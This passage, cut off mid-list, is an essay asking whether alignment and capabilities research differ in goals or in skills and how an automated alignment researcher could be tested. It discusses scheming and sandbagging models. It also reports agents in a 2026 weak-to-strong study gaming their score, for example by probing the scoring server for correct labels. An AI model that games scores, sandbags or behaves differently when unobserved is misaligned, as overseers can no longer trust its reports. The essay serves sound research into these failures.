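# Whether alignment research and capabilities research differ in goals or in skills, and what an automated alignment researcher must therefore be tested for

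## The automated alignment researcher and the claim about goals

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little or no human direction. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. Companies use it on chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other alignment researchers study how to catch a model that deceives its overseers, or try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. Capabilities research is research on making AI systems able to do more, such as by designing better networks or using computing power more efficiently. Researchers commonly use both terms but dispute where the boundary between them lies.

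AI already helps to build better AI, and the more it helps, the faster capabilities advance. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans, they will probably run out of time, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back. One way to avoid this is to automate alignment research too.

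Somebody then has to decide when such a researcher exists. Some people think alignment research takes the same skills as capabilities research and differs only in what the researcher is trying to achieve. If they are right, the natural test, which is to give the system research problems and see how well it does, is not enough, because a system could pass it without having the goals of an alignment researcher.

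### From a minimum viable product to a "human-level" researcher

The idea in its present form goes back to *alignment mvp* (2022), a blog post Jan Leike wrote while leading alignment work at OpenAI. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike suggested that humans might not be able to solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but might still manage the smaller task of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and then using it to help align its more capable successors.

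The smaller job looked manageable to Leike for several reasons. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines work faster and can try many things at once. Judging an idea is often easier than having one, so researchers could generate a hundred or even a million ideas with a model and keep the best. The system would not have to be fully aligned either, because a model can do useful research without access to the open internet and without telling its users everything it knows, as long as it sometimes tells them something helpful. Alignment research was also short of people in 2022, and automation would let a company turn computing power into progress.

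In July 2023 OpenAI adopted the proposal as a company plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team gave itself four years to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it at enormous scale, and align stronger systems step by step. The announcement lists what aligning the first such researcher would take: a training method for tasks that humans find hard to grade, automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and a stress test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. It has no similar list for making the model competent at research,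 and OpenAI seems to have expected that competence to come from elsewhere.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that alignment research would be automated task by task, with humans moving to the remaining tasks, and that the gains would become really large only once 99% or 99.9% of the tasks were automated. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a forum post from the same year, explains why using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a system does a fraction p of the work instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99% of it makes the job 100 times faster. Leike had spoken of doing thousands of years' worth of research every week. Even one thousand years per week is a speed-up of 52,000, which would require automating about 99.998% of the work.

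The post also describes a more modest scenario, in which the AI writes whole papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human spends one hour reading and judging each. That is a 100-fold speedup, limited only by the hour of checking. How much anyone can safely shorten that hour depends on how much they can trust the system that wrote the paper. So the plan depends on trust fairly soon, even for someone who cares only about speed.

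AI now does a good part of such work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, though none of it fully autonomously (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026).

### The same-skills view as an argument

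Call the position that the two kinds of research need the same competences, and differ only in the researcher's goals, the same-skills view. It leads to a conclusion about the milestone in four steps:

- Alignment research and capabilities research need the same skills, such as designing experiments on neural networks, running them, reading the results and choosing what to try next.
- They differ in what the researcher is trying to achieve.
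- An AI that can do capabilities research can therefore do alignment research as well.
- What separates such an AI from an automated alignment researcher is motivation, that is, whether people can trust it to pursue the right aim.

No standard text sets out all four steps, so the argument has to be assembled from the views of people who each hold part of it, some of whom would reject the rest.

Leike comes close to saying that alignment and capabilities research need the same skills. According to *alignment mvp*, most of the time spent on empirical alignment research looks like time spent on ordinary machine-learning research. OpenAI recruited on the same assumption, calling superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and inviting successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch. When Filan remarked that OpenAI wanted to recruit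 AI just as it recruited humans, Leike agreed. Leike was also clear that the aim was to build something useful "that we trust is aligned enough to hand off these tasks to", even if that meant giving up some ability. But Leike did not think the skills overlapped completely, and treated the vaguer questions of alignment, such as which directions are promising, as separate from the engineering.

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* divides building an automated researcher into two tasks, making a model capable enough for the work and aligning it, and expects the skills for alignment and capabilities research to overlap significantly. Another forum post, *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, extends the claim to the least mechanical part of research, coming up with the right question. It argues that this takes much the same kind of thinking in every field, though fields differ in degree.

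The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* comes closest to making the whole argument. It opposes a proposal that safety researchers deliberately improve the AI skills whose weakness holds back alignment research, such as reasoning about messy conceptual problems. It does so partly because the same weaknesses probably hold back capabilities research too, so fixing them would speed up both. The post then argues that an AI must be both good at conceptual alignment research and trustworthy before that research is handed over to it. It predicts that trustworthiness will be the harder condition to meet, because skill will probably emerge by itself as models become more capable.

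### The premise that usually goes unsaid

The argument depends on that last expectation more than it seems to. If alignment and capabilities research take the same skills, an AI that has the skills for one has them for the other, but it may have neither. In 2022 no AI had them. Leike wrote in *alignment mvp* that AI was nowhere near doing alignment research better than humans, and a year later, according to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, OpenAI had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and got little use out of it. Someone could have fully accepted the same-skills view at that time and still said that AI lacked the ability. To conclude that only motivation remains a problem, one also has to assume that AI already has the skills, or will get them whatever alignment researchers do.

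There are reasons to believe the addition. Leike thought it very likely that AI would automate machine-learning research in any case, with the timing limited mainly by how capable the models were. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that companies that want to sell more than good coding assistants will have to teach models research judgement, because capabilities research needs it too (a benchmark score can go up without the model becoming more useful, so somebody has to pick the right benchmark). Claude's share of the work at Anthropic also supports the addition, at least for the kind of research an AI company does every day.

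A long reply under *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* disputes the premise. The critic grants that today's models are aligned well enough to be useful, and infers that skill is what limits them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the critic writes, is much more helpful for empirical alignment work than the older Opus 4.1. If distrust were the limit, a more able model that was about as well aligned should not have helped so much more. The post's author, replying to a different commenter, argued that for high-stakes work "a better AI safety researcher" will simply be one that people can trust, because alignment results are so hard to verify. The two positions are compatible, since skill can limit what AI adds to alignment research as long as humans check the results, and trust can become the limit once they have to rely on results they cannot check. On that reading, the claim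 that the remaining step is motivational is about a particular stage, and anyone who uses it as a definition has to explain why that stage has come.

### Three things "goal" can mean

The argument also uses the word "goal" loosely. It can mean the purpose of the experiment or paper, the motive of whoever does the work, or the aim of the organisation that assigns the work and decides what happens to the results.

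An engineer with no experience in alignment might have answered OpenAI's 2023 call and worked on a better method of training models on human feedback. The project's aim is alignment, but the engineer's motive might be the salary or the pleasure of a hard problem. OpenAI, which assigns the work, wants safer systems, but it also sells ChatGPT and could use the new method to improve it. All three descriptions of the work's goals can be accurate at once, and someone who read only the resulting paper could not tell what the engineer's motive had been.

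Some people would still sort research by motive. In a 2024 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, *defining alignment research*, one contributor argues that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term effects of their work. By that standard, a person who is purely curious about how neural networks function would be doing basic science rather than alignment or capabilities research. This seems to conflict with another remark in the discussion, that Chris Olah, known for research on the inner workings of neural networks, has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment.

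The same-skills argument shifts between these meanings of "goal". When its defenders say that the two fields differ in their goals, they most plausibly mean the aims of projects, but when they conclude that only motivation remains, they mean the motivation of the model. A user can give a model an alignment project in one sentence, by telling it to look for ways of detecting deception. That instruction doesn't ensure that the model will work on the problem honestly and as well as it can, whether or not anyone is watching. The model doesn't have to care about alignment, any more than the engineer does, but it has to do the assigned research faithfully. "The AI has the right goal" therefore demands too much if it means that the AI is devoted to alignment, and far too little if it means only that someone has assigned it the topic.

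The organisation's aim also matters because, if the skills are the same, any automated alignment researcher is also an automated capabilities researcher, and its owner chooses how to use it. Leike saw this in 2022 as one of the main drawbacks of the plan, and *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* suggests that an alignment team might have to avoid sharing the system. In the conversation with Filan, Leike said that a model good enough for alignment research could probably also improve its own capabilities. He was not too worried, because new large training runs take months and because the alignment community is smaller and so gains more if AI helps both communities equally.

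Whether that holds depends on what "equally" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI makes each of them ten times as productive, the ratio stays at one to ten. If it adds the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to each side, the ratio becomes 10,100 to 11,000, nearly even. The second case requires the AI's owner to give both sides the same computing power, and companies do not do this at present. Reuters reports that in a sample week in July 2026 about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative, because it had classed computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

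### Capability and propensity

For models, the field has more exact terms than "skills" and "goals". A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. If the same-skills argument is right, the capability for alignment research will come with general research ability, and propensity is what needs testing. Researchers can ask what the model does, and under which conditions, without settling whether it has motives in the human sense.

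Leike illustrated the difficulty in a 2023 conversation with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast by comparing two AI systems. One truly wants to do what people ask, while the other pretends to when people are watching and does something else when they are not. They behave identically under observation, so they would get the same mark on any research exam, even though only the first is an automated alignment researcher that anyone should want.

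Carlsmith, who uses "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, argues that there will be a real gap between an AI having this ability and people being able to use it safely. Carlsmith thinks an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of top-level alignment research. It would probably need that ability itself, since a rogue AI that builds a successor has to make the successor share its aims. So somebody would probably own a system with the ability for some time before any loss of control. Carlsmith is mainly interested in the failure where the owner does not manage to get the research out of it safely. A scheming model, which covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, might damage the research while appearing to help, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

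The same essay shows that "motivation" is too narrow a name for what remains. Carlsmith discusses models that aren't scheming but still fail to do good alignment research, because the field is young, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and because adapting the models takes a lot of tedious work. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability it has, and this can fail even when the model is willing. Carlsmith admits that these obstacles overlap heavily with the obstacles to making a model capable in the first place.

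A good propensity isn't strictly necessary either. One of Carlsmith's options is to extract safe, expert-level research even from a scheming model. Carlsmith finds this "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require very good ways of judging the research itself, without relying on trust in its source.

Poor work from a model on an alignment problem has at least three possible explanations: the model cannot do the work, it can but holds back, or nobody has yet found the prompt, tools or training that would bring out the ability. Good work rules out the first and third for that problem, but it does not show that the model would work as well on a problem where no one could tell good work from poor work.

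## Deciding what makes a piece of work alignment research

Anyone testing a model on alignment research has to choose the problems, and experts disagree about which problems belong. The forum post *PSA* (2026) argues that almost nobody in AI safety works directly on aligning superintelligence. It includes the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, and some academics and independent researchers, and treats most other safety work, such as measuring what models can do, as indirect help. One critic of *PSA* asks why the Alignment Research Center's speculative attempt to understand the inside of neural networks should count when attempts that build on existing methods do not. The critic would also include people who make commercial models more honest and people who study how misalignment comes about. A test based on *PSA*'s selection would be heavy on theory, while one based on the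 critic's would look much more like ordinary machine-learning work, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

People who distinguish alignment research from capabilities research usually look at what the work leads to, what the researcher is trying to do, or the work itself.

### Judging by effects

One appealing definition counts work as alignment research to the extent that it helps people make AI more aligned, and as capabilities research to the extent that it helps them make AI more capable. This fits the reason people care about the difference. A funder worried about deceptive AI gains nothing from a project that sincerely aims to prevent deception but has no effect, and should welcome a useful result from someone who has never thought about alignment.

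Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argued against this criterion in *defining alignment research*. He objects partly that nobody can predict the effects of research well. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that apply to everything on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles for all of life. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to generalize in the same way.

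Much alignment work also advances capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more obedient and better at completing tasks coherently. Scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people check work too difficult to check unaided, can catch misbehaviour and produce better training data. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, lets researchers inspect a model's reasoning and can also help them steer the model towards better performance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of rational agents, kept research secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

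Even in hindsight, the effects of a piece of research can be hard to determine. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers pushed AI forward, Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Ngo takes this as evidence that RLHF did a lot to make ChatGPT usable. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if the company had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Beth Barnes, another researcher, notes that the smaller model was trained to satisfy the raters' own preferences, so the comparison probably overstates how good it was. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and people who know the subject well still disagree about what RLHF contributed, so an examiner is unlikely to be able to determine the effects of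 a paper that a model has just written.

Experts also disagree about which effects are good. According to *defining alignment research*, people who think alignment is very hard, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, tend to find most existing research useless or harmful. Christiano has defended developing both RLHF and AI agents built on language models. Part of his defence is that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. On this argument, a capability gain today can improve safety. In 2026 Ngo replied that safety researchers had used this kind of reasoning to justify speeding up nearly every input to AI progress. A commenter on the forum post *A note about differential technological development* similarly complains that most of the ways a piece of work could help alignment have not happened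 yet, so researchers can reach any conclusion about its net effect and will want to conclude that their own work is good.

Part of the difficulty is that the ordinary meanings of "alignment" and "capabilities" overlap. A chess programmer intends the program to win, so a stronger program seems both more capable and closer to what the programmer wanted. One respondent in the forum thread *Alignment and capabilities* avoids this by defining alignment as the AI *trying* to do what its designer intended it to try to do, so a weak program that is trying to win is aligned but not very capable. The respondent grants that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes AI more useful, alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research, though a very small part.

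The effects criterion also leaves out most of machine learning. Ngo calls work that improves performance in a narrow domain, and probably will not generalise far, "applications research", and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities. Comparisons of how many people work on each side can therefore mislead. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research computing used for safety can also mislead, because it depended on how the company classed work that served both purposes.

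### Judging by goals

A commenter on Ngo's post proposed a simpler definition. Research is alignment research when its goals are "primarily about how to make AIs aligned", and capabilities research when its goals are primarily about making AIs more capable. The commenter explained that some people wake up wondering how to design a training run that will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The commenter would like many of them to assume instead that their colleagues will succeed, and to ask whether the resulting system would be aligned and how to make that more likely.

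Anyone can apply this definition to themselves without making a forecast. It also allows the same experiment to belong to either field, so it fits the same-skills view best.

Ngo first replied that many researchers don't have alignment as a goal. They may want to understand how neural networks work, or how agency works. Other people in the field guess that the results will help alignment more than capabilities, but that isn't the researcher's goal. Conversely, someone might design a training run for a frontier model to study the model and so advance alignment. Ngo suspected that a fair number of the people scaling up models at Anthropic think this way, and under the definition they would all be doing alignment research.

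According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, justified scaling up OpenAI's early language models largely by arguing that it would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. If a project's stated purpose decides whether it is alignment research, then the scaling that led to GPT-3 was in good part alignment research. That is a strange result for a definition meant to separate alignment research from capabilities research.

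In response to the suggestion that work done purely out of curiosity is basic science, Ngo gave the example of Chris Olah, whose value to alignment Ngo rates highly. Under the goals definition, a reader could go through all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. Ngo had talked to Olah and was confident that Olah cared about alignment, but could not tell whether the motive was 10% curiosity and 90% alignment or the reverse, and doubted that the proportion was meaningful.

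Ngo was more worried about what the definition would do to institutions. Scientists are supposed to judge the research rather than the researcher, partly because breakthroughs have often come from people whom the establishment disliked. If grants, workshop places and mentoring were awarded for having the right motives, they would in practice go to people who had learned the right phrases. Ngo would rather see an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by neural networks and thinks little about alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. Ngo thinks the history of science, from Newton to Darwin, shows that interest in the subject is one of the best predictors of a breakthrough.

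The commenter still thought motives were easier to judge than effects, because people usually state their motives. The commenter also meant the definition as advice about what to work on, not as a way to decide who gets published. Another participant disagreed with Ngo about hiring and preferred the person who cares. This participant cited Sam Marks, whose attempts to make interpretability useful seemed to achieve more than most work in the area, but admitted that Marks builds on the work of people with less practical aims.

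Another participant called Olah's work roughly irrelevant to alignment and attributed this to motivation, but when questioned said the verdict rested on a detailed view of what the alignment problem is, not on Olah's motives. The commenter who had proposed the goals definition also conceded that funders should ask whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment and ignore the applicant's intentions. Both therefore judged other people's work by its expected effects. The goals definition works well for choosing what to do next but much less well for judging the result. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that many quarrels over the boundary are really about whether someone is a good person for doing the research.

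Ngo's later history, *What just happened?*, gives another reason to be careful with stated motives, which can tell an outsider little. In 2021 OpenAI was developing WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo recounts that one of its developers presented it as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and that several researchers who cared about alignment joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo thinks people in this position often deceive themselves, because an argument that their work helps is easy to find and pleasant to believe.

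### Judging by the work itself

Ngo's own proposal was to look at two features of the research. The first is attention to the worst case. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers mostly want to prevent the worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may appear mainly when the model expects nobody to notice. The second is attention to cognition, meaning what goes on inside the model. Ngo compares machine learning today with psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied only what animals and people visibly did. Ngo argues that when a model acts consistently across many different tasks, its behaviour becomes hard to predict without looking at its internal workings. Wanting a scientific understanding of deep learning is too broad a test by itself, because most research on training algorithms will mainly help people design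 better ones.

*defining alignment research* combines the two features in a grid, with one typical field in each cell. The explanations in brackets are additions.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (larger models and training runs) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failure) |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) |
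| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a network) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out the network's computations) | Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) |

Capabilities research is work near the top left, alignment research is work near the bottom right, and everything else falls between. Ngo admits that the placement is subjective. For instance, adversarial robustness is in the engineering row because the best defences in practice are rather makeshift, even though scientists have studied it rigorously. The grid conflicts with *PSA*, which counts AI control as indirect help, whereas Ngo places it in the worst-case column. The commenter who favoured goals saw no great value in moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and thought it might even do harm. Ngo agreed and promised to add that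 a direction's place on the spectrum should depend on how feasible it is.

A reader can apply the grid to a paper without knowing anything about its author, which matters when the author is a machine. A later review of *defining alignment research* accepts the approach but suggests two refinements. The reviewer would replace "cognition" with explanation of the underlying mechanism, since a study can look at a model's internals and still report only that changing some setting raises the score. The reviewer would also replace "worst case" with robustness. A fragile method is fine if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but they need a robust method when even one failure is unacceptable. Talking about averages also leaves open which situations the average covers, and rare failures can have systematic causes.

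The reviewer adds two axes. First, research should improve our understanding of both the AI and the humans it should serve, because alignment is a relation between them and humans are confused about their own preferences. Second, research should be precise, and mathematical where possible. Precision alone is not enough, since scaling laws precisely predict how a model's performance improves with size but do not explain the mechanism.

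The reviewer also says that deep and robust work helps both capabilities and alignment. Shallow and fragile work is often enough to advance capabilities but is unlikely to be enough for alignment. Someone could therefore have a successful career in capabilities research without ever needing the kind of understanding that alignment may require, and the same would be true of a model that learned research from such careers.

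By 2026 Ngo had given up on the term "alignment research". *What just happened?* describes an attempt to rescue the distinction and concludes that people had stretched the term too far. Ngo now favours research that aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. Ngo treats integrity as something people show by their conduct, above all by criticising the powerful when few others do. A declared wish to do good is much weaker evidence. An examiner who drops the term still has to choose which work to set, and the grid can help with that.

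### One project, three answers

Suppose a team improves AI critics, which are models that point out errors in code written by other AI systems. Ngo cites a paper in which such critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

If we classify research by its effects, the answer depends on how the company uses the critics and on whether one expects such methods to work on stronger models. The critics may catch a coding model that slips a security hole into a program, which helps alignment. The company may also use their verdicts to train the next coding model to write better code. In *What just happened?* Ngo suspects that the difficulty of grading such work will be the next big obstacle to capabilities. On this view, most scalable oversight will be good enough to produce training data for current models but too weak to supervise much stronger ones, which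 would make the critics mainly capabilities research. Someone who expects each generation of critics to be able to check the next would classify the same critics as alignment research.

If a team's goals determine whether its work is alignment research, the team is doing alignment research when it wants to catch sabotage and capabilities research when it wants a better coding product. Two teams could then publish the same paper and belong to different fields. Within one team, the project's purpose, the engineers' motives and the company's aims may also differ.

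If the work itself decides whether a project is alignment research, we have to look at how the team builds and tests the critics. Measuring the average number of errors they find in ordinary programs is engineering for the average case. The team could have another model hide flaws as well as it can and study the few that get past the critics, which moves the project towards the worst case. It could go further and search the coding model's internal activity for signs that the model knew about a flaw and did not report it, which would be research on cognition.

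A project's purpose influences its design but doesn't determine it. A team worried about sabotage has a reason to practise on hidden flaws, while a team improving a product mostly needs to find the common ones. But a team that sincerely wants to catch sabotage may still report average performance, because it is easier to measure and looks better.

### What each criterion asks of an AI

Testing a model by the effects of its research would mean waiting for those effects or forecasting them. Two examiners who disagree about how hard alignment is could forecast different effects and give the same paper opposite marks, so the marks would depend as much on the examiners as on the model.

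If alignment research is defined by its goals, a model changes field whenever the purpose of its assignment changes. A user can ask it to improve critics in order to catch sabotage, then ask for the same improvement in a new session in order to train a better coder. The model has the same abilities in both sessions, so if it can do the capabilities job, it can do the alignment job. The examiner only has to test whether it works as well and as honestly when the stated purpose is alignment.

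That conclusion holds for jobs that differ only in purpose. But an alignment goal can also lead to questions that a capabilities team would rarely ask. The commenter who proposed the goals definition gave the example of how an AGI trained with RLHF might behave if it had a credible opportunity to take over and plenty of time to think about it. Answering that requires reasoning about a system that does not exist yet, using evidence from systems that have had no such opportunity. The goals definition does not guarantee that a good engineer, or a good engineering model, can do this.

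If alignment research is defined by the properties of the work, it may require a separate skill. *Defining alignment research* compares the field with cybersecurity. In an ideal world, most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, Ngo writes, highly secure systems take a different set of skills, and companies seldom produce them unless security is some team's main priority. Worst-case failures in AI are similarly hard to study, because they are rare and researchers who attack a model to provoke them find only the failures they are clever enough to find. A model that has learned research by raising average scores may have had little practice at finding such failures.

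Two years later, Ngo wrote that making models better at alignment research was "obviously extremely similar" to making them better at capabilities research. This need not contradict the earlier cybersecurity comparison, because the later remark is about what companies now call alignment research, much of which Ngo thinks blurs the line with capabilities. The work in the bottom right of the grid could still require different skills from capabilities research. Whether the two fields share their skills therefore depends partly on how much of the companies' work counts as alignment research.

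The cybersecurity comparison also contains two explanations that Ngo does not separate. Ordinary engineers may write insecure software because they lack the skill, or because their employer rewards speed and features. These explanations are hard to separate in people, since those who prioritize security also spend years getting good at it. But an examiner can change a model's priority by telling it that a single hidden flaw in the program matters more than any number of ordinary errors, and then check whether it finds flaws it missed before. If it does, it had the skill and needed only the instruction. If it still misses them, the examiner has to find out whether it lacks the skill or is not trying.

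## Measuring whether the skills are shared

Until recently, people judged whether AI was equally good at alignment and capabilities research mostly from their own experience with it. For example, in the discussion under Anthropic's January 2024 announcement, *Introducing Alignment Stress Testing at Anthropic*, one participant complained that Claude sped up AI progress much more than it sped up alignment, because it was decent at programming and terrible at philosophy. Another replied that most interesting alignment work was "just ML [machine learning] research", as was most capabilities work, so models were about equally good at speeding up both. The reply was probably by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, since it gave "catching AIs red-handed" as an example of interesting work, and he wrote a post with that title.

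The reply made exceptions for work that does not look like machine learning. Its writer estimated that 60–90% of conceptual work was communication, such as finding the right way to frame an idea, and that models could in theory help with this. For the thinking itself, the writer found them "pretty worthless". The writer expected models to be worse at mathematical theory than at machine learning, but not by much. These judgments were about the models of early 2024.

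The forum post *LLMs for Alignment Research*, from the same year, took the complainant's side. Its author got useful code out of Claude but only "garbage" about the mathematical philosophy of AI safety, and found this odd because both jobs involve turning an ordinary-language description into a formal specification. Perhaps there is less training text for mathematical philosophy, or it is harder, or Claude is too ready to agree with the user. A footnote adds that models help beginners more than experts, so the author may be a worse programmer than safety researcher. Any comparison of how useful a model feels on the two kinds of work has this problem, because the impression depends on the user's skill as well as the model's.

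In the 2023 conversation with Filan, Leike had already suggested where the difference might lie by sorting the tasks of alignment research into two groups. The first is work an engineer would also do to make AI more capable, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is everything else, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the field of machine learning to automate the engineering in any case, and thought alignment teams should work on automating the second group, which Leike considered large.

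Capabilities researchers also have to decide what to investigate, so Leike's division describes two skills that both fields use, perhaps in different proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deciding what to do takes up 20% of capabilities work and 50% of alignment work, and that an AI does all the engineering instantly but none of the deciding. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research then goes five times faster and alignment research only twice as fast. An observer might conclude that the AI has the skills for one field and not the other, even though both fields need the same skills.

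Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work more finely, ranking four kinds from easiest to hardest to automate. They are carrying out a specified experiment, open-ended technical work within one domain, formalisation, and strategic judgement about what the field should work on. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question, for example by defining deceptive alignment exactly enough that someone could write a reliable test for it. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to take over nearly all the specified work within 6–12 months, and expected humans to keep the judgement about formalisation and strategy for at least 18 months. Plenty of benchmark results supported the forecast about specified work, but Africa called the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asked readers to point out a good benchmark.

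Africa's forecast rests on five properties of a task: how easily someone can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many domains the work combines. A capabilities project can have any of these properties as easily as an alignment project. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* applies a similar method to both fields, rating five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors that should make them easier or harder to speed up. Such ratings are one person's forecasts. Measuring the skills means having models do the research and scoring what they produce. Two studies did this for alignment in 2026.

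### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, and will make mistakes that the systems could have avoided. In the experiment, a small language model stands in for the human teacher and a larger one for the smarter system. The larger model learns from the smaller one's answers, including the wrong ones. The copies of Claude had to find a training method that makes the larger model as good as it would have been if trained on correct answers.

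On the main dataset, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The study scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance with the method − teacher's performance) / (student's performance with correct labels − teacher's performance)

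Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% after training on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap, for a score of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. With the invented accuracies above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% accuracy for the humans and 79.4% for the agents. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

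Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It could post findings to a shared forum, copy the others' code, and send its predictions to a server that returned the PGR. One method, which scored 0.78, prompts the untrained student with several wordings of each question to get its own predictions. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, combines the student's and teacher's predictions by Bayes' rule into corrected labels, trains the student on those, and repeats the process with the improved student. On this problem, at least, the two fields clearly overlap. The method uses statistics and machine-learning engineering, and a company could use it to get a better commercial model out of cheap, unreliable labels.

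The humans made the larger decisions. They chose the problem, the datasets and the score, and gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without those starting points soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions on how to work also made the agents worse. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to code rushed into full training runs, whereas the others tested an idea with little compute before committing to it. Wen and colleagues compare this early testing to how expert researchers behave.

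The comparison with the two researchers probably overstates the agents' lead. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, together they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so their score of 0.97 comes from data that had guided their search for five days.

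A fairer test is whether the methods work on data the agents did not use. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect they asked the model for its opinions too crudely, but they did not try richer ways of asking. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets at hand, which would make such failures common.

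The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some retrained with many random seeds, kept the model that did best by chance and used it to train the next. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

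The authors had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Tricks such as extracting labels from a server take skill, but not skill at supervising a stronger model, which makes PGR an awkward measure of research ability.

Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success, and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research does. It does not present its agents as general-purpose alignment scientists.

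### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a cleverly worded request gets the model to help with something harmful
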